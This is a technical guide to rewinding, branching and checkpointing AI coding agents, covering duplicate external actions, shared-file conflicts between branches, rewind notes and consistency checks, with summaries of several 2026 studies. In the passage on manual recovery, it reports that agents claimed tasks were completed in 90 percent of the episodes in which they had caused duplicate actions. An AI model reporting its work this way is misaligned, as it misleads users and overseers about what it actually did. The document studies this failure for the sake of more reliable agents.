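An agent program can combine these methods. The first three steps must be in place before the agent acts because they preserve information that a rewind would remove.

1. Sort the tools that act on outside systems into repeatable, compensable and irreversible.
2. Have the program, not the model, create the key for each action and attach it to the request.
3. Log each attempt before the action and each result after it, in a place that no rewind restores.
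4. When the user asks for a rewind, list the effects logged since the checkpoint and offer to reverse those that can be reversed.
5. When the restored agent requests an action that matches one in the log, return the logged result. When the request differs from the logged one in a way that matters, stop and require an explicit new branch.

A repeatable action has the same result however often the agent performs it. A compensable action has a counterpart that offsets it, such as a refund for a charge. Suppose the agent in the running example had also updated a ticket, pushed its commit and rented a test server.

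| Effect | Type | What to do when rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| Set the ticket's status to "in review" | Repeatable | Nothing, unless someone has changed the status since |
| Pushed a commit with the timeout at 60 | Compensable | Push a new commit that reverses it |
| Rented a test server | Compensable | Cancel it while its identifier is still at hand |
| Emailed the colleague | Irreversible | Keep the record, and send a correction if one is needed |

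Developers have to do most of the sorting themselves. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov, 2026) finds that the shared interfaces between agents and tools usually don't provide a way to tell whether an effect occurred or whether anything can compensate for it. Mistakes can be serious, as when Atomix sent 300 messages under a wrong label, so it is safer to treat a tool as irreversible if there is doubt.

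#### Creating the keys

Li recommends that the agent program assign one key to each intended action and replace any key that the model supplies on a retry. After a rewind, it is hard to decide what counts as the same intended action. A key based on the full text of the request changes whenever the model rewords it. A key based on the step number can be the same for two different actions, because step 14 after the rewind may not do what the old step 14 did. The service would then reject the new request or return the result of the old one.

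A better basis for the key is something from outside the conversation, such as an invoice number, or an identifier that the program creates when the user approves the action and stores in the log. Even with such a key, a reworded payment may produce an error. Li modelled the billing service on the payment company Stripe, which rejects a repeated key if the request's details have changed. That error is much better than a second charge, and the program can avoid it by checking the log before it contacts the service. Developers should also find out how long a service keeps its keys, because a user may rewind days after a payment.

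#### Reversing effects

As with the renamed script, it is best to reverse an effect before the rewind, while the context still contains the details needed to do so, such as order numbers. Reversing an effect rarely restores the earlier situation in full. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and people may have downloaded a commit before it was reverted. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it.

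A refund is itself an external effect. If the user rewinds to a point after a payment but before its refund, the context shows only the payment, and the agent may refund it again. The program should therefore log compensating actions in the same way as the actions they reverse. It should also log a copy of the approval for each action, because after a rewind the message in which the user approved a payment may no longer be in the conversation. *Always-On Agents* argues that an outside commitment must remain traceable to the state that authorised it.

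#### Returning the logged result or starting a branch

Step 5 comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change from run to run, such as request numbers and times, and compares those that show the agent's intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the two calls have the same intent, ACRFence returns the recorded response without sending the new call to the service. If they differ, it blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one and requires a new branch. If the call would reuse an approval that has already been used, ACRFence tells the agent before the call goes out.

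In the running example, the user rewinds both the conversation and the files, then asks the agent to set the timeout to 45 and notify the team. The new email has the same recipient as the logged one but a different timeout. ACRFence would block it and show the agent the earlier email, which gave the timeout as 60. Once the user has agreed to a new branch, the agent can write a correction that mentions the earlier figure.

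Zheng and colleagues proposed this design but have not built it, so nobody has measured how well it works. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or that someone could deliberately mislead it. A program could instead compare a few fixed fields for each tool, which is more predictable but requires a developer to choose the fields. Either method can fail when the user repeats an action on purpose. If the user wants to send Bob another $500, the request is identical to the logged one, so the program would return the old receipt without sending any money. The user needs a way to declare a second payment, and the program has to make clear when it returns an old result.

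Some attempts will have no logged result to return. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts three outcomes when a run recovers from such a gap. The run can return a result recorded earlier, bring the outside system to the same state as before, or stop and report that the state is unknown. For an email or a bank transfer without a key, stopping is often the only safe choice. Li's agents stopped fairly reliably when a service gave them no way to check whether a write had completed. Under that condition, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87 percent of the episodes in which a fault had hidden a completed write. They also caused fewer duplicates than when they could look up the result, because the lookup was often out of date.

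Most current tools do few of these things, but a user can do much of the work by hand. Before rewinding, the user can ask the agent to list every action it has taken on outside systems since the checkpoint, with identifiers, and to reverse what it can. The user can save the list outside the project folder, then compare it with the service's own records, such as the sent-mail folder or the bank statement, because the agent may miss duplicates it has caused. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate.

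## Branches that share one set of files

Many tools let the user start a second path, called a *branch*, from an earlier point in a conversation while keeping the current one. Branches can interfere with each other if their agents work in the same folder, because neither agent's context includes the other's edits. Branches made up only of messages don't have this problem.

### How branching works in chat products

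A chat product with branches stores the conversation as a tree, in which each message follows one parent message. When the user edits an earlier prompt, the program adds the new wording beside the old one, under the same parent. The model's context is the path from the first message $m_0$ to the current message $m_n$:

$$C(m_n) = (m_0,\ m_1,\ \dots,\ m_n)$$

Messages on other paths stay in storage, but the model doesn't receive them. Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model*, for example, explains that whichever version of an answer the user selects becomes the context for the next message.

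ChatGPT has two kinds of branch. Editing an earlier prompt creates the first kind. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wthrhonda211 reported that about 300 messages had disappeared after an edit, although search still found them. A reply explained that the messages were on a different path, which the user could reach through a "2/2" switch beside the edited prompt. The second kind, "Branch in new chat", copies the history up to a chosen message into a new conversation and leaves the original intact, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025). The user can delete such a branch separately, according to a reply to Bharat_Chourasiya in *Delete individual messages*.

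ChatGPT's controls for editing messages and returning to earlier versions have changed more than once. Users in *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* complained that an update let them edit only their last message, and one wrote that the branches they made instead had filled their chat list. In May 2026, a user in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT* (2026) replied that the switch still appeared in Chrome, while Edge offered a new conversation instead. Another user in the thread said the arrows were missing in Chrome too, so they couldn't reach earlier versions of their messages. Copying the old path before editing keeps it available if the controls are missing.

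Some other products follow the same pattern. Copilot Chat on GitHub's website lets users switch between versions of a message and its response, according to GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025). Editing a message in Opal Chat creates a branch and keeps the original message and its first response, according to Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat*. The evidence for Claude and Gemini comes from a personal website, Artificial Ideas, which reports that Claude lets users switch back to the earlier path and that Gemini overwrites it. The site also warns that Gemini's behaviour had changed in the previous few weeks.

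There is little research on whether branching helps users. A news article, *OpenAI Adds Branching Feature to ChatGPT for Side Conversations*, mentions a 2024 Tsinghua University study that found linear chat interfaces increase cognitive load. This second-hand finding concerns the effort of following a conversation, not the state of files.

### What chat branches still share

In a conversation without tools, the path holds all the state, so switching to another path leaves nothing out of date. Once the product can save memories, run code or act in the user's accounts, a branch can also change things outside the path.

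OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe memory and connected apps as belonging to the user's account, so a memory saved on one branch probably reaches the others. Suppose a user who lives in Porto explores a move to Lisbon on one branch, and ChatGPT saves Lisbon as their home. Back on the original branch, ChatGPT may then plan for Lisbon. ChatGPT can also update events in a connected calendar. If it moves a meeting on one branch, the meeting moves for both, but the other branch's context still gives the old time.

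It is less clear whether branches get separate copies of generated files and code sandboxes, because the descriptions of branching above only explain what happens to messages. According to OpenAI's notes, each task in Codex Cloud, its service for running coding tasks on remote machines, has its own isolated workspace, but that entry doesn't cover branches within a task. A user can check by asking for a new file on one branch, then switching to the other and asking for a list of the folder's contents. If the file is there, the branches share a folder.

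### Two agents editing one file

Suppose the user opens two branches after prompt 2 of the running example, when the agent has read the configuration file, which sets the timeout to 30. On branch A, the user asks for a timeout of 60. On branch B, they ask the agent to retry each failed request up to five times, which requires adding the line `retries = 5`. The agent works in the same folder on both branches.

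| Step | The file afterwards | What A's context says | What B's context says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changes the timeout and runs the tests | Timeout 60 | Timeout 60, tests passed | Timeout 30 |
| B writes out the whole file from memory with the new line | Timeout 30, `retries = 5` | Timeout 60, tests passed | Timeout 30, `retries = 5` |
| A commits its work as "Raise timeout to 60" | Timeout 30, `retries = 5` | Timeout 60, committed | Timeout 30, `retries = 5` |

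The commit contains B's new line and no change to the timeout, because the previous commit already had 30. Each agent acted correctly given its context. If B had inserted the line with an exact-match edit tool, the timeout would have stayed at 60, but B would still have told the user that it was 30.

The folder contains the combined result of both agents' edits, but each agent's context records only that agent's edits. After a rewind, one accurate correction can bring the agent up to date because only one path continues. With two active branches, any new edit on one can make the other's context out of date again.

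If B runs the tests while A is halfway through rewriting a function, the tests may fail for a reason that doesn't appear in B's context, and B may start repairing A's unfinished work. If A has renamed `retry.sh` to `backoff.sh`, B's attempt to open the old name fails, and B may write a new `retry.sh`, which leaves the project with two versions of the script.

### When one agent's undo removes another's work

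Coding agents make it easy to create branches that share files. To try a different approach without losing the current session, Anthropic recommends using the `/branch` command in Claude Code or starting the program with `--fork-session`. Anthropic's instructions don't mention copying the project's files, so it is safest to assume that the fork works in the same folder. Someone who tries an idea in the fork, drops it and returns to the original session will find the conversation as they left it but the fork's edits still on disk, so they should undo those edits in the fork before going back.

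Undoing has its own risk when two agents are at work. Suppose A starts on the configuration file at 10:00, and by 10:20 B has built a login page and added a line to the same configuration file. The user then rewinds A to 10:00. What happens to B's work depends on how the tool saves files:

- A tool that restores a snapshot of the whole folder removes the login page and B's configuration line.
- A tool that backs up individual files, such as Claude Code, leaves the login page alone. It would probably remove B's configuration line, because A had edited that file too.
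- A tool that skips files that have changed since its own last write, such as the current Copilot CLI, keeps all of B's work and also leaves A's change in the configuration file.

In the first two cases, B's context still records work that has gone.

Users have run into this in Cursor, where undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Zheng and colleagues list the fault in their survey of agent frameworks, citing a 2025 forum report titled *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*. This doesn't show how common the fault is.

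Parallel agents can also start by accident. According to the survey, a bug in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, sent each message twice and invoked the agent twice, resulting in parallel agents and repeated commits. The user never asked for a second branch and has no reason to look for one.

### Giving each branch its own files

The remedy is to give every branch its own copy of the world state, or as much of it as is practical. Methods differ in what they copy and how quickly.

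#### Git worktrees

A Git worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository. In the running example, `git worktree add ../project-b -b try-b` creates a folder for branch B, with its own Git branch. A and B can then each edit their own configuration file, and Git can compare or merge the results later.

A new worktree starts from a commit, so it lacks uncommitted changes and files that Git doesn't track, such as installed packages and local settings. If the user forks a session halfway through a task, the fork's context may describe edits that the new folder doesn't contain. Committing everything just before the fork avoids this. The fork's context may also contain full paths to the original folder, such as `/home/ana/project/config.toml`, and an agent that reuses them will keep editing the original files from the fork's session. To prevent this, the first prompt in the fork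 should name the new folder.

Both folders still share network ports and usually a local database. Git's stash, which sets uncommitted changes aside, keeps a single list for all worktrees of a repository, so an agent that restores the latest entry may bring in the other branch's changes.

#### Copied containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it separately from the rest of the machine. Copying a container also copies installed packages, which a worktree doesn't include. But DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), from a research group at Columbia University, points out that committing a container to an image drops its volatile state. If A has a server running or has set a variable in its shell, B's copy will have neither, even though both exist according to the context B inherits. DAPLab also argues that container tools are designed to move software between machines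 and are a poor fit for branching repeatedly within one live task.

*Waypoint* (2026), from the same group, saves the missing parts, including running processes, background jobs and the state of the terminal. E2B also captures them by saving the whole virtual machine, but this requires storing the machine's memory each time.

#### Copy-on-write folders

A copy-on-write folder copies a file only when a branch first changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a Linux file system that works this way. When a branch reads a file, BranchFS looks first in that branch's changes, then in those of the branches it came from, and finally in the original folder. If a branch deletes a file, BranchFS records a marker so that the original doesn't reappear.

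The program can show each agent its own branch at the same path. Old paths in the context then still work, because `/home/ana/project/config.toml` opens A's copy for A and B's copy for B.

Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Applying a branch's changes to the original took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Reading was slower with BranchFS, at 1,655 MB per second compared with 8,800 without it, though a mode that reads unchanged files directly reached 7,236. Wang and Zheng consider this fast enough, since a call to a language model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. They measured this on one small computer and didn't test how agents performed with the system.

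BranchFS makes the original folder read-only while branches exist, so the user can't edit it. A link that points to a full path outside the branch still leads to the shared file, so two branches that write through it will interfere with each other. BranchFS also doesn't undo network requests. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would reliably stop a discarded branch's processes, but they haven't built it. They also suggest holding actions that affect the outside world until a branch wins, much as Atomix does.

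The database company Turso offers a similar tool, AgentFS, which keeps an agent's changes in a single database file, apart from the source folder, and records every file operation.

#### A disk layer after every turn

The methods above require someone to create the branch before the work diverges. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to branch from any earlier turn. The paper uses this to train coding agents, which learn from successful attempts. These are rare on long tasks, and starting each new attempt from the beginning repeats hours of correct setup.

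SPROUT runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine. After every turn, it saves the parts of the disk that changed as a new layer and pairs that layer with the matching context. To branch, it starts a fresh machine from the saved layers, restores the context from the same turn and gives the branch its own layer to write to. It never branches from the middle of a turn, because only some of the agent's tool calls would have run and no context would match the disk.

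The researchers forbid background processes, so anything that lasts beyond a turn is on the disk and they don't need to save the contents of memory. An agent under this rule couldn't keep a development server running between turns. Their experiments on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, also ran offline, so no branch could affect a remote service.

The table gives the share of DeepSWE tasks solved. Four attempts count as a success if any of them succeeds.

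| Model | One attempt | Four attempts | SPROUT | Tokens, four attempts | Tokens, SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.5% | 68.1% | 85.8% | 1,409 million | 652 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% | 7,487 million | 3,897 million |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 92.0% | 98.2% | 4,614 million | 1,492 million |

The comparison isn't quite even, because SPROUT could try up to seven branches after a failed attempt and planned them using the output of the failed tests, which the separate attempts never received. The saving in tokens is easier to credit to branching itself, since a branch doesn't repeat the work before its starting point. Training the model Qwen3.8-27B on groups of branched attempts took 2.28 hours per step instead of 3.77.

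Replaying an agent's earlier actions in a fresh environment can also bring branches to a shared starting point, but it is slower and less reliable than restoring a checkpoint. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate phone and computer screens. Restoring a checkpoint took them about 3 seconds, while replaying ten steps took 11 to 16. They note that a replay can diverge from the original run when a screen loads at a different speed.

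### Bringing two branches back together

Git can combine two sets of file changes, but two contexts are harder to combine. The result would contain one reading of the timeout as 30 and another as 60, with nothing to show which is current. In practice, merging means choosing one world and one conversation to continue, and adding a summary of the other branch.

In BranchFS, once one branch commits, the others become invalid because the files they started from have changed. This suits several attempts at the same task, but not the running example, where A and B made different changes and the user wants both. Wang and Zheng leave combining branches to future work, which would start with branches that changed different files.

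Even when Git merges the files without a conflict, neither agent has worked with the result. Suppose A tested one 60-second attempt per request and B tested five 30-second attempts. The merged settings allow five 60-second attempts, so a request can take five minutes, twice the longest time either branch tested. A program that gives up after three minutes would work with either branch but could fail after the merge. The tests need to run again in the merged folder, and the agent that continues needs to know that both earlier results are out of date.

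The user can apply the same test as for a rewind and continue the conversation with more information that the agent couldn't find out again. To see where the branches differ, comparing their folders is better than reading both conversations. Liu, Wang and colleagues searched 248 attempts for cases where an attempt had reached a state already saved in an earlier checkpoint. Matching the full histories found 2 cases, while matching the contents of every file in the workspace found 91.

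Some research prototypes apply version control to the agent's history itself. Zheng and colleagues cite one, AgentGit, and note that such systems don't address irreversible outside effects. The summary should therefore list the other branch's outside actions, such as a second email to the colleague.

SPROUT's results suggest that the lessons from other branches matter more than the restored state. Normally, the model reviews the failed attempts and writes the first turn of each new branch. When the researchers removed that turn but still restored the disk and the context, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49.6 percent of the tasks instead of 85.8 percent. With a limit of eight branches, the model solved 91.2 percent when it ran them one after another, planning each after a review of the earlier failures, and 76.1 percent when it planned them all at once. The sequential version also used fewer tokens. Much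 of the benefit came from the details of the failed tests. When the model learned only that an attempt had failed, it solved 53.1 percent. A summary of an abandoned branch should therefore include the error itself, such as the name of the program that timed out after three minutes.

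## Bringing the agent up to date after a rewind

After a partial rewind, the agent keeps its outdated picture of the project until something new in its context contradicts it. A *rewind note* corrects that picture in a few sentences by listing what the rewind undid, what it left in place and what came out of the abandoned attempt. If the program doesn't write one, the user can type it at the start of the next prompt.

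### The update procedure

1. Check what the rewind actually changed. In a Git project, `git status` and `git diff` show how the files differ from the last commit, whoever changed them.
2. Tell the agent what the rewind undid and what it didn't, including any outside actions, and give the current values.
3. Have the agent read the files it is about to change or rely on.
4. Have it drop or re-run any conclusion that rested on undone work.
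5. Give it the next task.

The check in step 1 matters because a rewind can do less than the user expects. In the coding agent Kilo, "Revert to here" normally restores the files and hides the later messages. If no snapshot was stored, it rewinds only the conversation and shows a banner to warn the user, according to Kilo. Someone who misses the banner would tell the agent that its edits are gone when they are still on disk.

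In step 3, the agent needs only the file it will edit and whatever that edit depends on. If files have moved, it also needs a fresh listing of the folder.

Step 4 depends on whether the files or the conversation went back. After a files-only rewind, the user can ask the agent to list what it has tested or decided since the checkpoint and which files each item relied on. The agent can rerun quick tests. If a check would take hours to repeat, the note can say that the old result no longer counts. After a conversation-only rewind, the older conclusions need checking, such as the agent's finding at prompt 2 that no other script depends on the timeout. A later test result may still be valid, because the files haven't changed since the run. If so, the user can put it in the note so the agent doesn't have to repeat the test.

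Steps 2 to 5 fit in one message, with the task at the end. If the tool puts the old prompt back into the input field, the user should rewrite it, because it describes the files as they were when it was first sent.

### Notes for the running example

In the running example, the agent raised the timeout in `config.toml` from 30 to 60, renamed `retry.sh` to `backoff.sh`, ran the tests and emailed a colleague, here called Tom. The user then rewound to just before the edit. If only the conversation went back, the note could be:

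> I rewound our conversation but kept the files, so they are newer than the messages above. You already made two changes, and I want to keep both: the timeout in `config.toml` is now 60, and `retry.sh` is now `backoff.sh`. The tests passed with these files. You also emailed Tom that the timeout is 60. Read `config.toml` before you edit it.

Telling the agent that both changes should stay keeps it from "correcting" the 60 to match an old README. The sentence about Tom keeps it from sending a second email that reads like a first notice.

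If only the files went back:

> I restored `config.toml`, so your edit is gone and the timeout is 30 again. You don't need to undo anything. The script is still `backoff.sh`. Your test run used a timeout of 60, so its result doesn't apply to the restored file. Tom still has your email, which lists the timeout as 60. Read `config.toml` now, and run the tests after your next change.

If both went back:

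> You tried this once before, in messages you can no longer see. The timeout in `config.toml` is back at 30, but the script is now named `backoff.sh`, and you emailed Tom that the timeout is 60. I dropped that attempt because the login page froze for a minute when the server was down. If you write to Tom, correct the earlier figure.

A note can go out of date too. If the timeout later changes to 45, a note that gives it as 30 will be wrong, so it helps to name the file next to the value.

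A second rewind to the same point also removes the note, because the user typed it after that point. It helps to keep a copy outside the session.

### Showing the new value or reminding the agent to check

There is good evidence for including the value in the note, rather than only asking the agent to check the configuration file again. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office tasks in which a fact changed after the agent had seen it. In one task, the agent used email, a calendar and a booking portal to book a clinic appointment. After the portal showed the agent a session's location, the test program moved the session elsewhere without announcing the change.

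The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 on the same 16 bookings under three conditions. In the first, the confirmation step contained nothing extra. In the second, it included a reminder to verify the session and a link to the original record. The third added the current location to the reminder and link.

The other task was to approve insurance claims after the policy's limit had changed. The correct amount was

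$$\text{approved} = \min(\text{claimed} - \text{deductible},\ \text{current limit})$$

Here the researchers compared adding nothing with showing the current policy again before approval. The agent still had to work out the amount.

| Task and model | Nothing added | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claims, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
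| Insurance claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

In the booking task, the agent followed the link in only 1 of the 16 runs with a reminder. In the insurance task, the same model opened the policy again in all 10 runs without prompting. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have encouraged it to look. So a model that checks for itself in one task may not do so in another.

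The difference between the reminder and the value in the booking task is very unlikely to be chance. On 13 bookings the agent succeeded only when it saw the value, on none did it succeed only with the reminder, and on the other 3 the two conditions had the same outcome. If the conditions were equally good, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of all 13 falling the same way would be

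$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.00024$$

The paper contains twelve such tests. Correcting for that raises the figure to 0.0029, which is still well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The result for Claude Sonnet 5 is less secure. Showing the policy did better on eight claims and worse on none, so $p$ is 0.0078. That is significant under the test the researchers registered in advance, but correcting for all twelve tests raises it to 0.078. They chose that correction only after they had the insurance results, and they present it as an additional check. Gemini's improvement wasn't significant even before correction ($p$ = 0.0625).

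The reminder may also help more than the results show, but two successes against none is too small a difference to tell. Following the link used some of the agent's 48 permitted actions, whereas reading a displayed value used none, so part of the gap may come from the actions saved. Each model did each task once per condition, in two simulated workflows.

The agents that Kadu and colleagues tested were in much the same position as an agent after a files-only rewind, with an old value in the context and a new one in the world, though the study didn't test rewinds. Their reminder appeared on a web page late in the task, while a rewind note comes from the user before the work starts, so an agent may take the note more seriously. But the finding agrees with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where naming the changed file helped some agents and replacing the outdated text helped all of them.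 On this evidence, "the timeout is 30 again" is a better note than "check the timeout". When a rewind has changed many files, the note can give the values that the next task depends on and list the other files for the agent to read.

### What should cross a rewind

A note can also carry lessons from the undone turns, but some of what the agent learned there is no longer true. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give a method for separating the two. Their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), returns the conversation and the environment to a checkpoint and keeps a structured note outside the checkpoint. The note has four parts:

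$$\mathcal{M} = (G,\ E,\ H,\ F)$$

The following examples extend the running example.

| Part | Example | At the next rewind |
|---|---|---|
| $G$, the goal | Stop requests to the slow server from failing | Stays the same |
| $E$, lessons about the environment | The tests need the local database to be running | RIR adds new lessons |
| $H$, past routes | An earlier attempt got the tests to pass by raising the timeout in `config.toml` to 60 | RIR adds new routes |
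| $F$, the reason for the latest failure | With the timeout at 60, the login page froze when the server was down | RIR replaces it |

If the environment is in state $s_t$ and the conversation is $h_t$, a rewind to checkpoint $r$ gives

$$(s_t,\ h_t,\ \mathcal{M}) \longrightarrow (s_r,\ h_r,\ \mathcal{M}^+)$$

where $\mathcal{M}^+$ is the updated note. The environment and the conversation go back, while the note moves forward.

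The note never describes the current state. RIR leaves out "The timeout is 60" because that was true during the abandoned attempt but is false after the rewind. The note can instead say "An earlier attempt raised the timeout to 60", which stays true whatever the file contains now.

Observations need more care, because some depended on actions that the rewind undid. Suppose the agent noticed that `config.toml` has a `[network]` heading and that the tests take two minutes. The heading was there before the edit, so the agent can rely on it. The two-minute running time may depend on the longer timeout, so the note should give it as a past measurement and ask the agent to time the tests again. Yu and colleagues treat such observations as historical evidence that the agent has to verify.

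In one of their logs, an agent in a simulated house had to put a soap bottle in the toilet, but took a spray bottle from a cabinet and put that there. RIR rewound to a point before the mistake and kept a list of what each cabinet contained. The list let the agent skip the two cabinets it had searched before that point, and it found the soap bottle on the countertop.

RIR can leave out the current state because it restores the conversation and the environment together, so the restored conversation already describes the environment correctly. After a partial rewind, the conversation doesn't match the environment, so the note has to describe the current state. Any current value in the note should therefore come from reading the files after the rewind, never from the agent's memory of the undone turns.

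#### Results

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on three sets of tasks: household chores in a text world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), and questions that require web searches, code and files (GAIA). They compared it with an agent with no recovery method and with four existing methods, including Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with a written lesson from the first attempt. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across the three sets.

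| Model | Plain agent | Best alternative to RIR | RIR | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20 | 43.91 (Reflexion) | 47.00 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86 | 62.86 (plain agent) | 69.43 | 6.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91 | 73.50 (Reflexion) | 76.54 | 3.04 |

With DeepSeek-V3, all four existing methods did worse than no recovery attempt, so the largest gain is measured against an agent that never rewound. RIR had the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 1.97 points higher.

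To see what the note contributed, the researchers ran two reduced versions of RIR on 271 ScienceWorld tasks. One wrote notes but never rewound, and the other rewound but did not show the agent the note.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes without rewinding | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Rewinding without notes | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
| Both | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

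With DeepSeek-V3, the full system solved about 20 more tasks than the version that rewound without notes. With the smallest model, the difference was about 3 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The figures are averages of three runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied.

These results support giving the agent a note, but they don't show that RIR's rules are the best. The researchers didn't compare their note with one that also described the old state. Their experiments also restored the simulated environment in full, so the agents never encountered a renamed script that the rewind had missed.

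### When a note brings back the bad reasoning

When someone rewinds to get rid of a bad idea, a note to the agent can put that idea back into the context. The agent in the study by Zhuang and colleagues completed far fewer tasks without a note, but two of the failures that Yu and colleagues describe show what can go wrong with one.

In one task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, and every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." RIR's instructions tell the model to consider the agent's own state before other causes. The model still attributed the failures to the sink and the objects, and wrote in its notes that the agent couldn't interact with the cloth. The fourth rewind was the first to go back far enough to empty the agent's hand. The agent immediately picked up the towel again, and the notes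 still steered it away from the cloth it needed. It ran out of steps after nine rewinds.

In the other failure, the notes were vague. The agent had to make red paper and found a recipe that required mixing paper and red paint. Its attempts to pick up the paper failed, and the notes kept repeating the advice to find the correct name or method. The agent tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and read the recipe 13 times, but never tried to mix anything.

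Most of this is avoidable if the note contains events and leaves out explanations. A useful test is whether a stranger could check each sentence against the files or the session log. "Long timeouts don't work" fails that test and would put the agent off a timeout of 45. "With the timeout at 60, the login page froze when the server was down" passes it, and leaves 45 open. The instructions that RIR gives its model contain similar rules:

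- Count something as a fact only if the agent did it and saw the result. Plans and guesses don't qualify.
- Give the condition under which an action failed, since it may work under another.
- Don't claim that something is impossible or that a search was complete.
- Replace the old explanation of the failure instead of adding a new one beside it.

The agent also needs something different to do. RIR keeps instructions out of its notes, but the user can give one in the next prompt. In the red paper case, it would have been enough to say, "the recipe says to mix, and you haven't tried that."

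Sometimes it is best not to give the agent a note. If the rewind restored both the conversation and the files, no effects remain elsewhere, and the user is about to ask for something different, the agent has nothing to catch up on. A failed idea is worth mentioning only if the agent is likely to come up with it again.

### Who should write the note

The user, the agent and the program each have information that the others lack.

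| Writer | What it can supply | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | The reason for the rewind, which changes to keep, events outside the session | Exact values, changes by shell commands |
| Agent, before the rewind | Every action it took and the results | What the rewind will restore, and its own mistakes |
| Program | The files it restored and their current contents | The reason for the rewind, and changes it doesn't track |

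An agent has to write its note before the rewind, because it can't see the undone turns afterwards. Some agent programs build this step into the rewind. The coding agent oh-my-pi has a tool, off by default, for clearing a long investigation out of the conversation. The agent sets a checkpoint, explores, and calls the tool with a report of its findings. The program then replaces the messages after the checkpoint with the report. *dmail*, a tool for another agent program, does much the same and describes itself as a way for the agent to send a message to its past self.

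This works well when the agent has only been reading. According to oh-my-pi's documentation, the rewind doesn't restore files or the state of Git, and the program requires only that the report not be empty. If the agent changed a file while exploring and didn't report it, the change remains after the rewind, but the agent's conversation no longer includes it. The program stores the report as a hidden message, so the user may not notice the omission.

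A program can list the files it restored more reliably than a person or a model can. Qoder, another coding agent, can preview a rewind, listing the files it would revert and the number of lines added and removed, according to its maker. A developer could copy that list into the note, which would be especially useful with tools that rewind only the files, such as Anthropic's SDK.

The agent may see the program's list and still wrongly assume that the rewind covered everything. A note based on Kiro's records, for example, should say that any changes made by shell commands or MCP tools are still in place.

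The three sources work best together. Before rewinding, the user can have the agent add the files it changed and what it observed to its list of outside actions. After the rewind, the program's records and `git diff` supply the current values. The user then cuts any explanations that look doubtful and adds the reason for going back. If a program writes the note, it should let the user correct the text before the agent continues.

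## Testing whether a restored session is consistent

A restored session can open without errors even when its conversation and files don't match. Parts of a session that don't affect each other can safely come from different moments, so a test for mismatches needs a looser standard than requiring everything to come from the same moment. Computer scientists developed such a standard for networks of computers in the 1980s.

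### Consistent cuts

In their 1985 paper *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport asked how to record the state of several computers that exchange messages but share no clock. They compared this to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too large for one shot. The photographers can't take all the shots at once or make the birds hold still, but the combined picture should still make sense.

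In their example of an inconsistent picture, two computers pass a single token back and forth. Suppose one photographer records the first computer while it holds the token, and another records the connection after the computer has sent the token. The combined record shows two tokens in a system that can only have one. If the photographers instead record the connection before the token leaves and both computers while it is in transit, the record shows no token.

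The same applies to messages in general. Let $n$ be the number of messages the sender has sent at the moment of its recording, and $m$ the number the receiver has received at the moment of its own. The record makes sense only if

$$n \ge m$$

because nobody can receive a message before someone sends it.

A *consistent cut* is a combination of states that could have existed together in one uninterrupted run, even if they never did at any one moment. Wu and colleagues base their rule for a session's internal parts on this idea. Let $H$ be all the events that the saved parts of a session reflect, and write $a \prec b$ if event $b$ depended on event $a$. The checkpoint is consistent if, for all events $a$ and $b$ in the saved parts,

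$$b \in H \ \text{ and } \ a \prec b \implies a \in H$$

In the running example, $a$ is the edit that raised the timeout to 60 and $b$ is the test run. A files-only rewind removes $a$ from the files but keeps $b$ in the conversation, a combination as impossible as receiving a message before anyone sends it.

A session can pass this check and still mislead the agent. Stale beliefs also occur in uninterrupted runs, and the check covers only what has happened so far, so it can't catch the second email to the colleague. A useful test also compares what the agent read with the current files, and checks the agent's record of outside actions against the services themselves.

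### Five kinds of failure

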